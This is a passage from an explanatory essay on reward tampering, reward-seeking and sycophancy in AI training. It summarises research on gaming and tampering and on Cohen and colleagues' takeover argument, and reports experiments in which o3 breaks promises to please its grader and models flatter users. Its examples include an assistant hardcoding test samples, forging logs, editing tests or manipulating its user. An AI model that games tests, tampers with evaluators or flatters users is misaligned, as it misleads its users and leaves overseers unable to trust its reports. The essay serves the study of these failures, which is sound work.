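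Shah also explained that the comparison breaks down because the driver knows the destination, while people do not fully know what they want from AI and so cannot always give adequate feedback. Somebody therefore has to look after the process by which people work out what they want, and protect it from manipulation. The driving example has no such problem, since the wind can push the car off the road but cannot change where the passengers want to go. Shah also raised a difficulty for Millidge's hope: a system that maximises its current estimate of the reward may do best by disabling the process that updates the estimate.

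### Four routes to a better score

Suppose the invoice program gets large discounts wrong, and the test suite checks only three sample invoices. The assistant could earn a high score by repairing the program, or by writing code that recognises the three samples and returns the expected totals. The second approach leaves the evaluator unchanged and exploits a flaw it already had.

The assistant could instead falsify what the evaluator sees by replacing a log full of failures with a clean one before the user reads it. It could alter the scoring rule by editing the tests or the program that counts the passes. Or it could change the person who judges, by talking the user out of caring about large discounts or making the user fond enough of it over several months to rate everything higher.

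*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) supplies terms for these. The reward function (RF) is the rule that turns information about the world into a reward. RF tampering means influencing this rule in a way that breaks the conditions its designers relied on. Some researchers use the term wireheading when a system directly changes the program that computes the reward, or that program's output, as the assistant does by editing the tests. Feedback tampering means influencing how people train or update the rule, for example by influencing a user whose ratings train a reward model.

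The forged log is an example of RF-input tampering, in which the rule stays the same but receives false information. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its satellite receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. They also built a small grid world in which an agent earns rewards for diamonds in a goal area and can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens.

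They call exploiting a fixed flaw gaming rather than tampering. The distinction is not entirely clean, because they also describe RF-input tampering as a special variety of gaming in which false information fools an unchanged rule. It counts as tampering because the agent has changed the relation between the world and the information about it more than the designers intended, for example by taping a picture to the camera lens, whereas turning the camera is acceptable.

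The classification therefore depends on both what the designers intended and what the system did. Programmers routinely update obsolete tests, and a good explanation may rightly change a user's mind about what the program should do. Someone who sees only that a test file has changed, or that a user is more satisfied, cannot tell whether the assistant tampered.

### The corrupt-feedback model

Kumar and colleagues put this kind of influence into a single formula, extending an earlier model from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. At each step, the system takes an action and puts a question k to whoever provides the feedback, for instance "how good is this repair?" Let d be the true feedback. The system does not receive d itself. It receives

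observed feedback = c(s, k, d),

where c is the corruption function and s is the state of the world after the action. The state includes the test files, the logs and the user's frame of mind. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that c always returns d unchanged. In the general model, an action can alter s and thereby alter its own score.

The warm feedback network fits the same pattern. The true reading is d = 0.01·y, the state w is a running average of recent output, and c multiplies d by (1 − 0.001w), so the network's actual reading is 0.01·y·(1 − 0.001w).

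If the coding assistant's scores run from 0 to 10, the four routes look like this:

| Route | Term | Tampering? | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a fixed flaw | Gaming | No | 10 whenever the code recognises the samples, whatever d is |
| Falsifying what the evaluator sees | RF-input tampering | Yes | 10 while the forged log is in place |
| Altering the scoring rule | RF tampering (wireheading) | Yes | 10 for all work after the edit, until someone restores the tests |
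| Changing the person who judges | RF tampering (feedback tampering) | Yes | d + 2, up to a maximum of 10, for as long as the user stays lenient |

Gaming appears in c only if d means the score the designers intended. Everitt and colleagues used this meaning in 2017. One of their examples is a boat-racing game in which the agent circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and lost every race. In those states, c turns a true reward of zero into a high observed one. Kumar and colleagues wanted to study tampering by itself, so they assumed that the feedback supplied is accurate. Under that assumption, a flawed test suite would make d itself wrong, and c would not change it.

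The formula assumes that whoever provides the feedback knows the true state, but a user who sees a forged log does not. In this case, d has to be the rating the user would give after seeing the real log, and c converts it into the rating the user actually gives.

The same model can describe a change to the scoring rule, even though c acts on individual scores. Kumar and colleagues argue that changing the rule is equivalent to changing each score it gives, as long as the system receives the same numbers. The state records whether the change lasts. REALab, their simulated world, stores the reward as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. Each new reward resets the position of one block, so pushing that block causes only a temporary error. Pushing the other shifts every later reading, much as a hot resistor keeps affecting an amplifier after the output has dropped.

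### Why nothing can be learned if c is arbitrary

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* that the scores would carry no information if c returned the same number every time. Everitt and colleagues (2017) proved a stronger result: even scores that vary and look informative are useless to a system that cannot rule out any form of corruption.

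The measure of failure is regret, which is how much less true reward a system earns than the most it could have earned had it known the truth. Suppose the coding assistant has 100 tasks, and in each it can either repair the program or edit the tests. It observes a score of 0.6 for a repair and 1 for an edit. In one possible world, a repair is truly worth 0.9 and an edit 0.1. In another, a repair is truly worth 0.1 and an edit 0.9, but a different c produces the same observed scores.

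An assistant that always repairs has a regret of 0 in the first world and 80 in the mirror world. One that always edits has the reverse. Splitting the tasks evenly gives a regret of 40 in both, and no strategy has a lower worst case. People know from something other than the scores that the mirror world is absurd.

The general proof uses the same trick. Let true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let G be the total true reward a system collects in t steps. If M and m are the highest and lowest totals any strategy could collect, the system's regret is M − G. In the mirror world, each true reward r becomes 1 − r, and a matching change to c keeps every observation the same, so the system behaves identically. Its total there is t − G, the best possible total is t − m, and its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. Since M − m is the regret of the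 worst possible strategy, every learning method's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst strategy.

Everitt and colleagues say that the result is not surprising, because allowing every possible c removes any connection between observed and true rewards. The result means that anyone who learns from ratings relies on some assumption about c that has to come from somewhere other than the ratings. It does not imply that real ratings are worthless.

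Amplifier designers have such a source because they can measure the resistors separately. Even the faulty network in the invented circuit can be corrected for by someone who knows its formula, but nobody has a formula like that for a user's mood. The network's reading at the intended output of 100 is 0.9, so setting the target to 0.9 instead of 1 gives exactly 100.

Limiting the amount of corruption may not be enough either. Everitt and colleagues also considered a world where the agent can move freely between n states, at most two of which give false rewards. After visiting every state, the agent settles in the one that seems best. But its observations also fit a world in which that state is the worst and the one that looked worst is the best. In such a world the agent loses, on average, 1 − 1/n of the maximum reward per step, or 0.9 with ten states. This happens even if the agent doesn't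 try to maximise the observed rewards and uses them only as evidence about the true ones.

This happens because the agent learns about each state only while it is in that state, so it gets no evidence that a state is inflating its reward. Everitt and colleagues use the term "decoupled feedback" for reports on a state that come from outside it. These reports can expose the inflation if enough of them are reliable. A forged test log, for example, looks perfect, but someone can expose it by running the invoice program on a different computer.

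## When does a learning system gain by influencing its evaluator?

A system may be able to influence its evaluator without gaining anything. The coding assistant could change the colours in the test log without changing the pass count. Editing a test so that a failure becomes a pass, however, would raise its score. Researchers at DeepMind developed a kind of diagram for finding where such gains are possible. These diagrams apply to any system that chooses its actions to maximise reward, but researchers disagree about whether training produces such systems.

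### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. A decision node stands for something the agent chooses, and a reward node for a quantity the agent tries to maximise. Everything else, such as the contents of a file, is a chance node. An arrow from one node to another means the first can affect the second, except that an arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, so a process that takes several steps needs new nodes for each one.

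Two chains in the coding assistant's diagram lead to its score:

edit → invoice program → pass count

edit → test files → pass count

In their 2021 analysis of reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. On the diagram, this requires a directed path (a series of arrows that all point forwards) from a decision through the event to a reward. The log's colours fail this test because no arrow leads from them to the pass count. The difficulty of the user's request also fails because the assistant's edits do not affect it, even though it affects the pass count.

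Some measurements affect a system's reward only by informing its own choices. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat, with the person's fitness as its reward. The system cannot observe physical activity directly, so it relies on a step counter. Because the step count affects fitness only through the recommendation, the system would benefit from a more accurate count but not from an inflated one. If the designers had used the step count as the reward, the system would have gained by inflating it.

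A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one is present. If there is no directed path, influencing the event cannot be a means to reward. If there is a path, it may or may not be, because an arrow means only that one thing *can* affect another. For diagrams with a single decision, the 2019 paper proves that a suitable path guarantees an incentive under some choice of numbers, though not under every choice. Ruling out an incentive is also reliable only if the diagram is accurate. An analyst who forgets that the assistant can write to the test folder will leave out an arrow and wrongly conclude that the tests are safe.

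### Rocks and diamonds

In the running example that Everitt and colleagues use, an agent moves around a grid and pushes objects into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there and no rocks. At each step the agent receives

observed reward = D × (diamonds in the goal) + K × (rocks in the goal),

where the intended settings are D = +1 and K = −1. Suppose that one diamond and three rocks are within reach, and that the agent can switch K to +1 by stepping on a particular square.

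| What the agent delivers | Rock setting K | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| The diamond and three rocks | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| The diamond and three rocks | +1 | 4 | −2 |

Honest play scores 1. Switching the setting and delivering everything scores 4, although it is worth −2 by the intended rule. In the diagram, the directed path runs from the agent's step, through the rock setting, to the reward. If walls blocked off all three rocks, the diagram would look the same, but the switch would gain the agent nothing because K would multiply zero delivered rocks.

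Whether an agent gains by tampering also depends on how long it takes and what happens if someone notices. Suppose it takes ten extra steps, during which the agent earns nothing. Over T steps, honest play earns T and tampering earns 4(T − 10), so tampering earns more in episodes of at least 14 steps. Suppose instead that tampering takes no extra time, but an inspector may discover the switch and replace the score of 4 with −10. If the chance of discovery is q, tampering earns 4 − 14q on average, which is less than honest play earns once q exceeds about 21%.

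The version with adjustable settings that Everitt and colleagues analysed has two rocks, and the settings start out wrong, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. Visiting a square that represents the user corrects both. An agent that visits the user and then delivers the diamond scores 1. An agent that walks around the user and delivers the two rocks scores 2, although the designers would value this at −2. The agent gets the highest observed reward, 3, by switching only the diamond setting and delivering everything, which the designers would value at −1.

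Walking around the user counts as tampering under their definition, even though the agent leaves the settings alone, because the designers were relying on the user to correct those settings. It is also the worst of the three outcomes for the designers, even though it earns the agent less reward than the switch, so the reward an agent gains by tampering is a poor guide to the harm it does.

### Tampering by plan and tampering by accident

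A diagram shows where extra reward is available, but not how a system would find it. A system that predicts the consequences of its actions could work out that switching the rock setting would increase its reward, and switch it on the first attempt. A system that makes no such predictions could step on the square by chance and score well, and training would then make that step more likely. Everitt and colleagues note that competence often comes before comprehension, and leave open how advanced a system must be to find such opportunities.

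Two of their examples show the difference. In a 1954 experiment, rats could press a button that stimulated their brain's pleasure centre through an electrode, and they soon pressed it so persistently that they forgot to eat and sleep. One accidental press is enough to start this. By contrast, some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a specific sequence of moves. A capable agent might use the bug to set its own score, but it would probably have to plan the sequence, because random button presses would be very unlikely to produce it.

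The mathematics of training shows how much the accidental route depends on luck. Let p be the probability that a model tampers on a given attempt, and suppose, as in the grid, that tampering scores 4 and honest play scores 1. A basic reinforcement learning method adjusts the model in the direction that raises its expected score fastest. If one adjustable number controls the log-odds of tampering, ln(p/(1 − p)), each update changes it on average by

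η × p(1 − p) × (4 − 1),

where η is the size of the training step. The advantage of 3 is the same throughout, but p(1 − p) is about 0.01 when the model tampers once in a hundred attempts and about 0.0001 when it tampers once in ten thousand. Training therefore reinforces the rarer behaviour about a hundred times more slowly at first, and if p is zero it does not reinforce it at all.

Individual runs also differ from this average. If each attempt has a one in ten thousand chance of involving tampering, a run of 1,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of including any tampering. In the other 90% of runs, the system trains only on honest attempts, and making the successful ones more likely leaves less probability for everything else, including tampering.

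*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports an effect of this kind in games where a key usually works but a hammer is sometimes the better choice. Reinforcement learning generally improved the models' decisions about when to switch. On new problems, it closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the starting model and the best possible policy. But where switching was rare, training kept rewarding the key and cut the starting model's small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half.

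These games did not involve tampering, but training in which no tampering attempt succeeds should suppress tampering in the same way. This protection is weaker in a large run, because an action that a model takes once in a million attempts will probably occur about ten times in ten million, and training can reinforce each success.

### Why a capable planner might take over its reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced planner would tamper deliberately. They imagine a box that displays how well the world is going as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, and a computer reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

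The agent has to infer from experience what determines its reward. The reward might equal the number on the box or the number the camera reads. If the camera has always had a clear view of the box, both hypotheses fit every reward the agent has received. The agent can test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens. The camera will read the card and the reward will be 1, so the agent will learn that controlling the camera's view is enough to get that reward.

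Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and setting up the card means giving up one step's reward. Without the test, the agent expects a total reward of 600. If it runs the test and then does whatever works better, it expects 999 under the camera hypothesis and 599.4 under the box hypothesis. The test therefore increases the agent's expected reward if it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of more than about 0.15%.

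Cohen and his colleagues conclude that an agent taking control of its reward could be catastrophic. The agent would still face some risk of losing that control, for instance because people might remove the card. It could always use more energy and equipment to make that risk a little smaller, so it would compete with people for resources.

The argument depends on several assumptions, which they state openly:

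- The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what it could gain by learning more.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the box hypothesis.
- Testing the hypotheses costs little.
- The agent has a wide enough range of actions that some way of taking control exists.
- It can outmanoeuvre less capable agents, including people who try to stop it.

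The third assumption is less demanding than it sounds because the threshold in the example is low. Even an agent heavily biased towards the box would find the test worth making. The catastrophic conclusion depends mostly on the last two assumptions. A program that can only answer multiple-choice questions, for example, has few ways to reach a camera. But all six assumptions concern an agent that already chooses actions by their expected reward, and training may not produce such an agent.

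### Turner's objection

The AI researcher Alex Turner makes this objection in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). In common training methods, reward determines how the training procedure changes a model's parameters. The resulting model need not represent reward, let alone aim for it. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour, and those computations may concern something else.

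Turner describes a robot that earns reward for collecting rubbish. It might learn a rule that makes its arm grab rubbish when some appears near the centre of its view. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes this example to illustrate a "cognitive pattern", a computation inside an AI that influences its actions and gains or loses influence through selection. A robot made up of such patterns would press a button that delivers reward only if some pattern led it to. Turner adds that a robot with more foresight might deliberately avoid the button, because if it pressed the button, training would reinforce button-pressing at the expense of what it currently pursues.

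He leaves open the possibility that a trained system could come to seek reward, but says this would need a separate argument. His point also allows for accidental tampering. A coding model could acquire a habit of editing failing tests in the same way that the robot acquires a habit of grabbing rubbish, without any concept of a score.

Cohen and Turner can therefore both be right about different systems. Cohen's argument applies most directly to programs that choose each move by searching through predicted future rewards. For a language model, the outcome depends on which patterns training selects. One possible pattern is to work out what the evaluator wants and do that, which would earn high scores on almost any task. Experiments can investigate whether training selects it.

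### An experiment on OpenAI's o3

If an evaluator rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that follows the developers and a model that follows the evaluator will produce the same answers. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguished these two kinds of model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) by changing what models believed about their grader, the automatic evaluator that scores them in training.

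They began with harmless matters of style. A Python programmer can build a list with an explicit loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. The researchers used a language model to write thousands of memos, news articles, blog posts and other documents set in a fictional world where OpenAI's grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described what each party wanted but never how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

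gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when users prefer them).

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. Each set of documents had to cover both parties, because models drew conclusions about any party left out. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and began using them. The researchers did not state the preferences in a prompt, because a capable model might recognise the test and give the answer it thought the testers wanted.

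To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time, and the grader-pleasing copy favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing copy slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attributed this to that copy's weak training and to the original model already favouring the grader. Comparisons between stages of training are therefore more reliable than any single gap, because every stage is trained on the same documents.

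#### What changed during training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They used four checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different stages of training, from a run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference. The four parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law.

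o3's tendency to side with the grader against each of the other three parties rose from the early to the late checkpoints, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. Results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little. This suggests that training made o3 more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just more responsive to the documents in general. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some others.

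Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
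|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by about 68 in the late one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from the documents, so they did not create the dishonesty. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty removed most of that behaviour, even though the same documents said the leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could complete a task by falsifying a report to a regulator, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one later.

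The researchers also examined two models from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. Compared with the unmodified originals, the mean gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, even though the documents never mentioned editing tests. Training that rewards one kind of tampering may therefore also teach a model to look for whatever the grader rewards, which would connect the accidental route to the planned one.

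#### What the experiment settles

These results count against a strong reading of Turner's title, that trained models don't pursue reward. They are compatible with his actual claim that reward-seeking needs a specific explanation, and with the idea that selection can favour reward-seeking. Evidence from another model also counts against the strong reading. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that unspoken reasoning about graders grew during the training of Claude Fable 5, and that suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

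The results do not establish Cohen's conclusion. The o3 checkpoints adapted their coding style and broke promises, but the experiment did not test whether they would take control of the grader. It also could not show whether a model seeks the grader's approval as an end in itself or to reach another goal, since both produce the same behaviour while a grader is present.

The evidence that reward-seeking increases over training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may have changed the models in ways the researchers did not detect, and the models did not always recall the documents on more complex tasks.

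*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project for a training course, tried the method on Olmo 3 and did not reproduce the finding. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Its training may not have produced reward-seeking, but the method may also have missed it. Højmark and colleagues needed many rounds of adjustment to get reliable results, and they warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

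### What varied training favours

If training selects among patterns, its effect should depend on the mix of tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that quantifies the pressures making a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Variety may be one of these pressures. *Physics of RL*, an analysis of a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

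A simplified count shows how this could happen. Suppose that training consists of a million attempts, and that each environment has its own shortcut, which the model tries in 1% of its attempts there. The model also reasons about what the grader will reward in 0.01% of all attempts, and this works in every environment. Assume that both strategies always succeed and that these rates stay fixed.

| Number of environments | Successes for each shortcut | Successes for reward-seeking |
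|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

Training in a single environment reinforces the shortcut a hundred times as often as reward-seeking, but training in a thousand reinforces reward-seeking ten times as often as any one shortcut. If reward-seeking were ten times rarer at the start, it would take ten times as many environments for training to reinforce it as often as any one shortcut. The more careful toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar trade-off. Enough variety in the environments can make reward-seeking dominant after training, however rare it is at the start. On a plot with logarithmic scales for both its initial frequency and the variety of environments, the boundary of the region where it dominates is roughly a straight line.

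The count assumes that a success in one environment strengthens the same pattern in all the others, which may be only partly true of real models. It also leaves out the intended behaviour, doing what the user asked, which is just as general as doing what the grader rewards. Variety in the environments therefore favours reward-seeking over the intended behaviour only if the two conflict and training reinforces what the grader prefers.

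The hypothesis matters because adding variety is a standard remedy for narrow shortcuts. If a model has learned to recognise three sample invoices, it will fail when the samples change, and training can then correct it. But a model that works out what each new grader rewards will keep scoring well, and Højmark and colleagues point out that training then cannot penalise its strategy. Their comparison of o3 checkpoints does not test the hypothesis, because the later checkpoints had simply received more training. A direct test would train copies of the same model for equally long, some on a few environments and others on many.

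## Does training on human approval make models agree with the people who rate them?

A model can learn to please its evaluator without reasoning about the evaluator. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training on their choices makes agreement more common. The result is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a person at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. This is gaming rather than tampering as long as the raters' preferences stay fixed.

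### Why employees agree with their managers

Economists have studied this problem in workplaces. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have an incentive to conform to a supervisor's opinions when their pay depends on the supervisor's subjective judgment. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* sets out the basic model. A boss needs to estimate a number, such as the best value for a design setting. An employee can investigate, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate becomes. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can judge the employee's report only by how close it is to her estimate.

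This does reward effort, as long as the employee has no idea what the boss thinks. Suppose the boss's estimate is typically off by 3 units and a careless employee's by 4. If their errors are independent, the two estimates will typically differ by 5, the square root of 3² + 4². A careful employee who is typically off by only 2 will differ from the boss by about 3.6, and so will earn more.

The trouble starts when the employee can guess her opinion. Say his investigation points to 100, but he believes the boss thinks 80. A report nearer 80 now pays better. To see how the strength of the reward matters, add one assumption to the model, that he dislikes misreporting. Let k be the weight he puts on being close to the boss's estimate, relative to being close to his own, with both distances squared. His best report is then

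(100 + 80k)/(1 + k).

With no reward for closeness, k is 0 and he reports 100. At k = 1 he reports 90, at k = 4 he reports 84, and at k = 9 he reports 82. The more the boss pays for good work, the closer his report gets to her own opinion.

She can't solve this by removing the reward, because then the employee has no reason to investigate. Prendergast showed that firms may still do best to avoid incentive contracts and accept less effort in return for honesty. A developer who trains a model by reinforcement learning doesn't have that option, because the training requires a reward.

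### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and gave early evidence that AI assistants tend to tell users what they want to hear. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem, an argument or a maths solution if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user challenged correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. When users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often accepted the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

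All five assistants had learned from human feedback, but that doesn't show that the feedback was responsible. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model then predicted people's choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But the effect was small, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. People also favoured truthful answers when other things were equal.

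A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored sycophantic answers, which endorsed the misconception, higher than bare corrections 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the correction usually scored higher, but on the most difficult misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These figures describe a stress test more than everyday use, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts and the raters could not look anything up.

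Agreement isn't always a fault, of course. If a user is right, an answer that says so deserves to win. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account by classifying the user's claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on, in three sets of human choices. They measured how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one:

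| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had analysed, people had a real but modest preference for agreement, much of it on claims where agreement was appropriate. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred answers that did *not* go along with invalid moral claims. The amount of bias in human approval therefore depends on who does the rating, what they rate and what the developer asks them to judge. A model trained on many valid claims could still learn a broader association between agreement and reward, but this study examined people's choices and did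 not train a model on them.

### How training enlarges a small preference

A weak preference among raters can still have a large effect on a model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how for the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a penalty holds the model near its starting behaviour. Let λ be the optimisation strength, meaning how hard training pushes towards high scores. A larger λ makes the penalty count for less. If training finds the best possible compromise between reward and penalty, the new probability of each answer is

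new probability = starting probability × e^(λr) / Z,

where r is the answer's reward and Z is the average of e^(λr) over the starting answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Training in this idealised form invents no new answers. It only reweights the answers that the model could already give.

Now mark each answer to a mistaken user with a 1 if it agrees with the mistake and a 0 if it doesn't, and call this mark a. The reweighting changes the share of agreeing answers by

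Cov(a, e^(λr)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Agreement with the false belief therefore grows exactly when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights e^(λr) in the model's starting behaviour.

Suppose that 30% of a model's initial answers agree with a user's mistake and the rest correct it, and that agreeing answers score 1 and corrections score 0. At λ = 1, each agreeing answer gets a weight of e, or about 2.72, and each correction a weight of 1. The share of agreeing answers rises to 0.3 × 2.72 divided by (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7), or about 54%. The third column of this table continues the calculation, and the last column changes one detail.

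| λ | Weight of an agreeing answer | Share that agrees | Share that agrees if one correction in fifty scores 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 54% | 46% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 76% | 26% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 96% | 0.7% |

In an amplifier, by contrast, if the feedback fraction β is slightly off, the output settles close to a slightly wrong target, however high the gain. A reward that ranks agreement above correction has no such target, because it doesn't specify how much agreement is enough. Only the penalty for leaving its starting behaviour stops the model from agreeing every time, and raising λ weakens that restraint.

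Even a small bias among raters can greatly increase the share of agreeing answers, because the formula depends only on the product of λ and the reward gap, so a large λ can offset a small gap. In the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point gap means that raters prefer the agreeing answer 73% of the time. If they preferred it only 56% of the time, the gap would be about 0.24 points, but the share of agreeing answers would still rise from 30% to 53% at λ = 4 and to 83% at λ = 10.

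The effect also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If only 1% of the initial answers agreed, a one-point advantage would raise that share to less than 3% at λ = 1. Shapira and colleagues point out that when a model has little doubt about its own knowledge, there are very few agreeing answers for this process to amplify.

The last column of the table shows why the average reward can mislead. Most corrections score 0, but one in fifty scores 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.06, and mild optimisation makes agreement more common. Stronger optimisation concentrates on the best answers, which are corrections, and agreement almost disappears. Conversely, if a few flattering answers scored exceptionally well, strong optimisation could favour agreement even where corrections had the higher average. We therefore can't simply extrapolate from the effect of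 a little training to the effect of a lot.

#### Where the extra point comes from

Shapira and colleagues also traced the reward gap back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can create it, and it depends on the average log-odds with which raters choose agreement. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons without earning a higher average reward. Suppose nine-tenths of the agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the remaining tenth are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model scores it lower on average.

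Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Because of the second possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjectured that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, though they did not test this. The large figure for Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture, since its voters judge replies in their own conversations, but the three datasets differ in many other ways.

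In principle, a developer can cancel the effect by subtracting a penalty from answers that agree with a false belief. In the 30% example, a penalty of exactly one point keeps the share at 30% for every λ. Shapira and colleagues proved that the smallest sufficient penalty changes the trained model less than any other way of preventing the increase. But the developer needs a detector to identify false beliefs and the answers that agree with them, and training may reinforce answers that exploit the detector's mistakes.

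#### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and had a language model write 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Three public reward models, all trained on human choices, then scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, so the correcting answers usually scored higher.

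They next tried best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. The model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

The split by question correctly predicts a fall as well as a rise, which is good evidence for the mechanism. It may also explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results from optimising answers with Claude 2's reward model. Picking the best of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but reinforcement learning increased some kinds. The estimate of 30–40% is less secure because the agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so a reward model may have partly rewarded an encouraging tone.

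Approval from an AI judge can also make a model more likely to agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the instructions rewarded agreement anyway. One was to reward answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model on 20 pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair emphasising a value and the other suppressing it. Emphasising the value raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps and 3 points after 1,000 steps, from 36.9% to 39.9%. By the end, all 20 pairs showed a gap in this direction. However, the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. With 20 values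 picked at random, the gaps went in both directions.

### Is preference training the main source?

Shapira and colleagues explain how preference training can increase sycophancy, but a model may already be sycophantic when that training begins. Sharma and colleagues had observed sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning.

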